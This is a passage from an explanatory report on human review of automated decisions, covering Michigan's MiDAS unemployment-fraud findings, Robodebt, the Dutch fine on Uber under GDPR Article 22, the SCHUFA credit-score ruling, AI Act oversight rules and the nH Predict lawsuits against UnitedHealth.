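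In one case, the agency recorded that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay an $18,824 penalty. Cole disputed the finding in her lawsuit, although she had admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

The agency's director had the automated fraud findings switched off in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November 2015, the federal Department of Labor concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations, according to Judge Lawson's second opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's policy director testified that he had advised against the logic trees and that his superiors had not listened.

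### The review of 62,784 findings

In 2017, the agency finished reviewing the fraud findings from this period that claimants had not appealed. The table combines the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) with the total in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

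| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 findings) |

For each case, reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and, if so, whether the claimant had attempted fraud. In most of the reversed cases, they concluded that the claimant had unintentionally received too much. These claimants may still have owed some money, but not the penalty.

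Some sources still cite a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which the completed review does not support.

### What the gap between 85% and 44% shows

The agency reversed findings about half as often when staff were involved as when software alone made them. Staff may have prevented some errors, but the size of their effect is unclear because cases were not assigned to the two groups at random. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence, for example.

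The review also covered only accusations that had ended in a finding of fraud, so the figures leave out the false accusations that investigators rejected. The next table shows how much this omission matters, assuming that investigators upheld every sound accusation and that the 2017 reviewers were always right.

| Unfounded accusations among those referred | Share of these that investigators must have dismissed |
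|---|---|
| 85% | 86% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 44% | 0% |

In the first row, 850 of the 1,000 referred accusations are unfounded and 150 are sound. A 44% reversal rate would then mean that about 118 of the unfounded accusations became findings and investigators dismissed the other 732. In the last row, they dismissed none. We therefore can't tell from the published rates whether the review was excellent or useless.

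How much the staff did in the second group is also unclear. In May 2017, the agency counted about 28,000 cases in that group, not 22,589. Court records show that an employee sometimes only opened a case before the software completed it. An agency witness attributed the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, to a human examiner, but according to the system's log, the software had moved her cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

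Even without a comparison, the 44% reversal rate shows that staff involvement left thousands of unfounded accusations in place. Lawson explained that staff applied the same logic trees as the software. An examiner who got no answer to a questionnaire therefore had to find fraud, however weak the evidence.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. Reviewers had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. Reversals for all other reasons made up only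 about 13% of the cases reviewed.

More careful staff would not have prevented most of these errors, because averaging was the agency's policy. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had recommended averaging for cases in which employers did not respond and claimants gave no credible figures. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive, though that hesitation may have been one of the few safeguards claimants had.

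CSG did suggest that examiners review the software's recommendations, but they would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed. The extra effort would probably have discouraged corrections, as it did in the experiment with 2,784 participants described in the first section.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, much as European law restricts decisions made without human involvement. The ban would have applied to the findings made without staff, but not necessarily to those in which staff applied the same faulty rules.

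### Bauserman: damages under the state constitution

A federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, led to the first remedies. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that barred the agency from resuming automated fraud findings and required it to suspend collection and review past findings. After the review, the agency began refunding $20.8 million. Democratic legislators objected that the refunds left out costs such as late fees on people's other bills.

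The courts decided whether people could also claim damages in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a class action filed in September 2015 in the Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state. The agency had told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

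The state first argued that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month time limit ran from the date the state took someone's property, not from the date of the fraud finding. Bauserman and one other claimant had met this deadline, but a third had not.

In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people can seek damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court found that neither exception applied. The state pointed to the procedures in its unemployment law, but the majority answered that the claimants were challenging the seizure of their property without due process, not appealing a decision about benefits.

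Two of the dissenters, Justices Viviano and Zahra, argued that only the legislature may create a claim for damages. The majority also held that the state can be liable for violations by its employees even if the employees were not following an official policy. This rule is broader than the federal rule for cities, under which Williams had to argue that Detroit's own policies or lack of training caused his arrest.

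The ruling did not establish that the agency had violated anyone's rights, because the claimants had yet to prove their allegations. The parties then settled for $20 million, which the Michigan Attorney General announced in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (October 2022).

Most of the people the agency had wrongly accused received nothing from this settlement. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency put the number of wrongly accused people at about 40,000. The settlement covered only those who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard, and the 2019 ruling on time limits excluded some of them.

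The Court of Claims gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the class at about 3,000 people, so the average is $6,700 each before legal costs. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic life event.

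### The claims against the vendors

Five claimants also sued agency employees and three companies in federal court. In August 2020, Judge Lawson dismissed the claim against one of the companies, SAS Institute, for lack of jurisdiction (*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). The court lacked the power to hear the claim, so it did not decide whether SAS had done anything wrong.

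The other two were FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG, which advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency had made all the decisions. FAST had coded logic trees that the agency had written.

In 2021, Lawson refused to rule for either company without a trial. He found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that both had contributed to the harm and could have foreseen it. CSG had recommended averaging and helped write the request for bids, which required a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention". FAST had built the system and agreed to ensure that its letter templates met legal requirements for delivery.

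FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, at a time when no law prohibited automated findings. Lawson rejected this defence because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. FAST further argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could be sued. Lawson repeated an appeals court's earlier answer: "MiDAS did not create itself." For similar reasons, Judge McMahon later rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT.

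In June 2023, the majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) granted the agency's two remaining supervisors qualified immunity, which protected them from liability. By then Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and four claimants remained. The agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took any money. The appeals court held that no earlier case had clearly established that this process was inadequate, without deciding whether it was adequate.

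Private companies do not have qualified immunity, so this ruling did not end the claims against FAST and CSG. Those claims were still pending in June 2023, and no court appears to have held either company liable.

### Robodebt and the burden on the accused

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a similar flaw but used longer periods. The welfare agency divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to owe money for every fortnight on benefits.

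Before the scheme, staff had investigated such discrepancies and often asked employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old, and the agency used the average if they could not. Staff had little reason to question the resulting notices because of the targets described earlier. In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Benefits depended on what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, and average income did not prove that.

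In a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021, the Australian government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, in addition to refunding or cancelling more than A$1.7 billion in debts. Lawyers for the victims later reopened the case, using evidence from the royal commission. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

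In both schemes, the authorities made the people they accused responsible for catching errors. Asking them makes some sense, because they know when they worked. But they can help only if they receive the question, understand it and still have the records.

Silence is weak evidence of fraud because people have many other reasons not to reply. One Michigan claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, admitted that she deleted emails from the agency because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency treated her silence as fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, gave the agency a new address after one of its notices came back undelivered, but the agency never resent the questionnaire.

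This arrangement caught few errors in Michigan. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, while the agency later reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings, so *d* in the review formula was at most about 0.1.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for the rest. Not checking saved staff time, and MIRS News Service, citing the state legislature's fiscal agency, reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

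## Uber's driver deactivations and the European test of human involvement

According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software acted on suspicions of fraud by some European drivers before anyone had looked at their cases, much as MiDAS had done with benefit claimants in Michigan. European law already restricted fraud findings of this kind, which Michigan banned only after MiDAS had made them. On 21 August 2026, the authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the European rule and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

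### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. European regulators treat it as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

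A human can therefore be involved before or after a decision takes effect. Meaningful involvement beforehand puts the decision outside Article 22. Intervention afterwards is only a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception allows, and a driver may earn nothing while waiting for it. People also have to know that they can ask for it, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right.

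Guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018 require human involvement to be *meaningful* rather than a token gesture, because otherwise any company could avoid the prohibition with one click by an employee. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

### The fine

The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

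The Dutch authority concluded that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found a breach of Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

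Uber disputes the decision. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports its three main arguments:

- Uber says it has never automated a permanent closure. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the company told a Dutch news site that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That suggests it once did, unless the report paraphrased Uber loosely.
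- Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.
- Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. This number covers one year and leaves out suspensions, and the authority has not published a total.

Uber's own records may settle the first argument, which is about facts. The second raises a legal question, because a short suspension falls under Article 22 only if it significantly affects the driver. Two Dutch courts relied on the same European guidelines but disagreed about this. Hiessl (2022), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, explains that the Amsterdam District Court did not consider a temporary block significant enough, while the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did, because such decisions determine whether someone can make a living as a driver.

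The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The authority imposed 46% of that.

Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had made a final decision. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or were being challenged in court.

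The fine does not compensate drivers, who have to bring their own claims. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action. In a separate Dutch case, WIE International, a foundation for drivers, alleges that Uber also sets pay and allocates rides without meaningful human involvement. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, cites a preliminary estimate by economists it hired that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

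### The 2023 judgment on Uber's risk team

The fine concerns decisions that, according to the authority, nobody reviewed. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a harder case, in which Uber said employees had reviewed the software's flags before permanently closing accounts.

Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The drivers used their right to information under Article 15 of the GDPR to ask how the company had made the decisions. The court held that this right depended on whether the decisions fell under Article 22, so it had to examine what Uber's employees had done.

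*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's procedure, in which software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud and two members of a risk team then reviewed the case. Under an internal protocol, they had to look at facts beyond the software's output. According to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the earlier court ruling, Uber closed an account only if both employees agreed.

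On paper, this was a stronger safeguard than most of the reviews described so far. The court wanted evidence that it worked in practice, and looked for these facts:

- whether the reviewers were qualified and informed enough to weigh all the relevant information
- what they had done in each case, and how it had influenced the decision
- whether anyone had contacted the driver or let the driver respond before the account closed
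- whether Uber could give examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided what to do

Uber could not show this for three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court saw no evidence that the work of the team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court held that these three decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22.

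The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview can supply information that the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a detour. The Allegheny call workers had a similar advantage when they listened to callers. But an interview does not prove that the interviewer could have kept the account open.

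The burden of proof also mattered. Hiessl explains that the drivers needed only a plausible initial case, which Uber then had to rebut. Drivers know whether anyone contacted them, even if they can't see what happens in an office in Kraków. A company whose reviewers are careful but keep no records could therefore lose as well.

Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets about how it detects fraud. The court accepted that companies may protect such secrets, but did not accept that this justified withholding everything. Eurofound, an EU agency, records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to meet its obligations to the drivers, and that the company faced a penalty of €584,000.

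The judgment limits the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so people whose cases receive a proper human review cannot claim it. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit. An algorithm may play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes, and the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same right more broadly in 2020. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since narrowed the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person took the decision.

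### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

Uber ran the software and closed the accounts itself, but with credit scores, one company calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

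On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have had to explain the score, and the lender, which had not calculated the score, could not have explained it.

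A signature from one of the lender's employees therefore does not necessarily protect the company that supplied the score. In the United States, claimants are testing whether a vendor can be liable under discrimination law.

The court did not say how strong the score's influence must be, and a lender's refusal rate for low scorers does not show how strong it was. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The score added only five refusals if staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing it, but 75 if they would have refused 20. To measure the score's influence, the lender would need staff to assess some applications without it.

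According to Hiessl's summary, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had also treated a decision as fully automated if internal guidelines virtually force an employee to rubber-stamp the algorithm's findings. Michigan's examiners, who had to follow the agency's logic trees, were in a similar position.

The table lists the SCHUFA and Uber driver cases alongside three other disputes about work that Hiessl describes. Glovo delivers food, and Ola is a taxi app.

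| System | What people did | Under Article 22? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's account closures, three drivers | Two employees had to agree, but Uber could not show what they did | Yes | Amsterdam Court of Appeal |
| Uber's account closure, fourth driver | Interviewed the driver first | No | Amsterdam Court of Appeal |
| SCHUFA's credit scores | Lender made the final decision | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on the score | Court of Justice |
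| Glovo's allocation of deliveries | Set the parameters and made a few corrections | Yes | Italian data protection authority |
| Amazon's draft feedback for warehouse staff | Supervisors could use or ignore the draft | No | Hanover Administrative Court |
| Ola's safety alerts | Phoned the driver to check | No, the software only notified the company | Amsterdam Court of Appeal |

In the Glovo case, people had designed the system and could adjust it, but this did not count as involvement in decisions about individual riders. Amazon's supervisors could ignore the draft feedback, though the ruling does not show how often they did.

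### A checklist for meaningful involvement

The checklist below turns the guidelines and the court rulings into questions that a deployer can ask about its own review.

| Element | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer reject the output and make that decision stick? | A written mandate, and past reversals that took effect |
| Competence | Does the reviewer know the subject and the tool's usual mistakes? | Training records and results on seeded errors |
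| Information | Does the reviewer see more than the score, including the person's reply? | The case file as the reviewer saw it, with notes of any contact |
| Time | Can the reviewer examine the file before the decision takes effect? | Caseloads and the time spent on each case |
| Records | Could an outsider reconstruct the review? | Reasons for approvals as well as for reversals |

The 2018 guidelines call for a human reviewer who has authority and competence and who considers all relevant data. They also say that companies assessing a system's risks should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. They set no minimum time per case, but nobody can consider all the relevant data in a few seconds.

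In March 2025, the Dutch authority published draft guidance that goes further. According to PPC Land, the guidance says reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. A company could not demonstrate this with a log of overrides alone and would also need results from tests with seeded errors.

Companies have some reason to suspend an account before anyone reviews it, because a fraudulent driver can keep overcharging passengers in the meantime. But Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at Uber's decisions first. Such reviews need not be expensive. If software flagged 1,000 drivers a week and each review took ten minutes, about four full-time employees could do the work. Interviewing every driver, which the 2023 judgment gives companies reason to do, would take longer.

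The law may change in companies' favour. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would have made it easier for Uber to argue that it needed to automate suspensions, but Uber would still have had to let drivers contest them.

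### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 applies to decisions, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for the systems that inform them. The Act regulates AI according to risk, and its high-risk category includes systems used to evaluate workers or to decide whether to end a working relationship. Such a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Uber's fraud detection, which used dozens of rules, might therefore fall outside it, and Michigan's logic trees probably would. Article 22 applies to software whether or not people wrote all of its rules.

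Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
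- stop the system safely

The AI Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. South Wales Police also required two people to agree, but the Act requires separate verification.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act's rule on automation bias can work. One problem is that Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias also depends on conditions the deployer controls, such as workloads and targets. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not explicitly require them to reduce automation bias.

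Awareness may not be enough anyway, since wrong advice misled the physicians in the 2025 chatbot trial despite their training.

The other problem is proving automation bias. A reviewer who approves a wrong output may have deferred to the software or made the same mistake independently. The bias shows up only in a comparison with decisions made without the software, like the one in the British mammogram experiment, and few deployers have such data. Even with it, a regulator would have to decide whether the provider had failed to make reviewers aware of the bias or the deployer had given them too little time. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and that providers and deployers both be held responsible for the bias.

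Writing about the draft Act in *Between Humans and Machines*, Biber (2024) objects to relying on human oversight when the system itself is unjustified, arguing that oversight cannot make an otherwise unlawful system legitimate. Biber also points out that the people affected make mistakes, such as misspelling a name on a benefit application, that a human official might forgive but an automated system might not.

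The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 22 remains the main European rule on human involvement in decisions like Uber's.

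### The new Product Liability Directive

Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 establishes who must pay when a defective tool injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether standalone software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

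Three of its rules are especially relevant to decision-support tools. First, manufacturers can be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they still control the software, for instance by updating it. A manufacturer could therefore face a claim if its hospital tool starts missing tumours after an update.

Second, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, an injured patient might argue that an interface that made effective oversight impossible was such a breach. Htin noted a separate presumption for technically complex cases, but to rely on it the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

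Third, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. If defective software misses a tumour and a radiologist approves the result, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the radiologist. It may be able to recover part of the money from the radiologist or hospital. The manufacturer can still argue that the software was not defective, because even a good tool misses some tumours.

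The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except where the property or data is used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A patient whose cancer was missed may therefore have a claim, but an Uber driver who lost income or a borrower refused a loan does not. The driver and the borrower can instead seek compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if they can prove a breach and the damage it caused.

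## Health insurers' denials: doctors who sign and software that predicts

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted proof that Uber's risk team did more than confirm what the software had flagged. American patients now want similar proof about the doctors who sign health insurers' denials. They accuse UnitedHealth and Humana of letting a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for care, and Cigna of having doctors reject claims in bulk. All three companies are contesting the lawsuits, and no court has found any of them liable.

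### What nH Predict forecasts

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of those eligible choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under contract with Medicare. These plans cover *post-acute care*, such as several weeks of nursing and physiotherapy after a hospital stay. The insurer decides on coverage before or during this care, so a patient who loses coverage must pay for the care or leave.

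The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion, manages post-acute care for UnitedHealth's plans. Its program nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program uses diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and draws on a database of six million people.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the program forecasts for a stay in a skilled nursing facility: the function the patient will regain, the length of the stay, the amount of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need afterwards. UnitedHealth says the facilities, patients, families and naviHealth's staff use this information to plan. The plaintiffs say that patients and their doctors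 rarely see the reports, and that staff refuse requests for them, saying they are proprietary.

A particular patient may need a longer or shorter stay than is typical. Similar patients may have left after 17 days because they had someone at home to look after them. Some of the earlier stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the forecast would partly reflect past coverage decisions.

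### Who decides to stop paying

According to UnitedHealth, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients through their stays. Coordinators may approve coverage but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

Citing reporting by the health news site STAT, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecast. UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

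If the target existed, its effect would depend on whether it applied to each patient or to an average. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave the coordinator no discretion. An average across 50 such patients would allow 10 days of leeway on 1,000 forecast days, all of which would be used up by one patient who needed 10 extra days.

The forecast could influence coverage even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely true. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set when they review whether a patient still needs the care. A medical director can end coverage only after a coordinator refers the case, so an earlier review could let the insurer stop paying sooner. UnitedHealth says coordinators are responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgment to set it.

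Requiring a doctor only for denials is sensible because it makes the more harmful decision harder to make. CSG's proposal in Michigan did the opposite by requiring staff who disagreed with the software to get a manager's approval. But requiring a doctor protects patients only if the doctor considers the case afresh, and the chatbot trials described earlier suggest that doctors who see a wrong forecast may follow it.

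### Lokken v. UnitedHealth: a promise of human review

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who was hospitalized with a fractured leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth confirms that it denied coverage during his later care and did not pay for the services he received after the denial. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

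Patients must normally take a Medicare dispute through four levels of appeal before they can go to court. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final level, which would mean hardly anyone could complete the process. They also alleged that patients who went without care suffered injuries that a later payment could not repair.

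The other obstacle was *preemption*, the rule that federal law displaces state law on certain subjects. Medicare law regulates what plans must cover and how they make coverage decisions. Five state-law claims, including insurance bad faith and unjust enrichment, would have required the court to judge those same matters, so Tunheim dismissed them.

The two claims that survived were breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about a member's care. A court can compare that statement with what UnitedHealth did without deciding whether any patient needed more nursing care.

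The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that nH Predict is inaccurate. An insurer that promises that a clinician will make coverage decisions but lets a program make them has broken its contract, even if the program is excellent. Because this protection depends on the contract's wording, an insurer could avoid such claims in future by describing automated decisions in its plan documents, although it would still have to follow Medicare's rules.

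Tunheim has not decided what it means for a physician to "make" a decision. UnitedHealth could argue that a doctor's approval is enough, or that its coordinators count as clinical staff. The plaintiffs could reply that a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends has not made the decision. Judge McMahon took a similar approach to the grant terminations, examining who had chosen the grants even though the acting chair's name was on the letters.

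### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused, and her *Order* (2026) of 9 March required much broader disclosure, with some limits.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
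|---|---|---|
| The software | How nH Predict works, its development goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who make post-acute care recommendations, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
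| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute decisions | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The split fits the contract claims. Source code would help show whether the forecasts are accurate, while staff records can show whether employees were free to reject them.

Elkins also ordered documents from before July 2019, when naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth, so that the plaintiffs can look for changes. She cited a 2024 Senate staff report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase cannot show which of them caused it. It also does not prove that the extra denials were wrong.

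### The dispute over damages

In August 2026 the two sides argued over how to calculate damages for a broken promise of human review. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) mainly argues that the patients overpaid for their plans. They say they would not have paid the same price if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised process. Alternatively, they seek compensation for the harm the breaches caused.

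On 10 August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the *filed-rate doctrine*, which bars damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The plaintiffs answer that they object only to paying for a service they did not get, not to the price. They also want to know whether UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict.

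The plaintiffs argued that the request came too late, because UnitedHealth had identified the defence by mid-May. Elkins allowed the request at a hearing on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on 4 September.

The defence could defeat the overpayment theory even if UnitedHealth broke its promise. The alternative theory would be harder to pursue as a class action, because patients differed in their injuries and their need for care. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on liability and none certifying a class.

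### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

In their complaint, the patients accuse UnitedHealth of using a model that it "knows has a 90% error rate". The figure comes from an allegation that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials, but news reports often repeat it as a measurement of the software.

According to the complaint, roughly 0.2% of patients appeal. Together, the two figures provide very little information about the denials that patients did not appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them, and 18 of those appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate among all denials depends almost entirely on the 9,980 that nobody appealed.

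| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,016 | 10.2% |
| 50% | 5,008 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90.0% |

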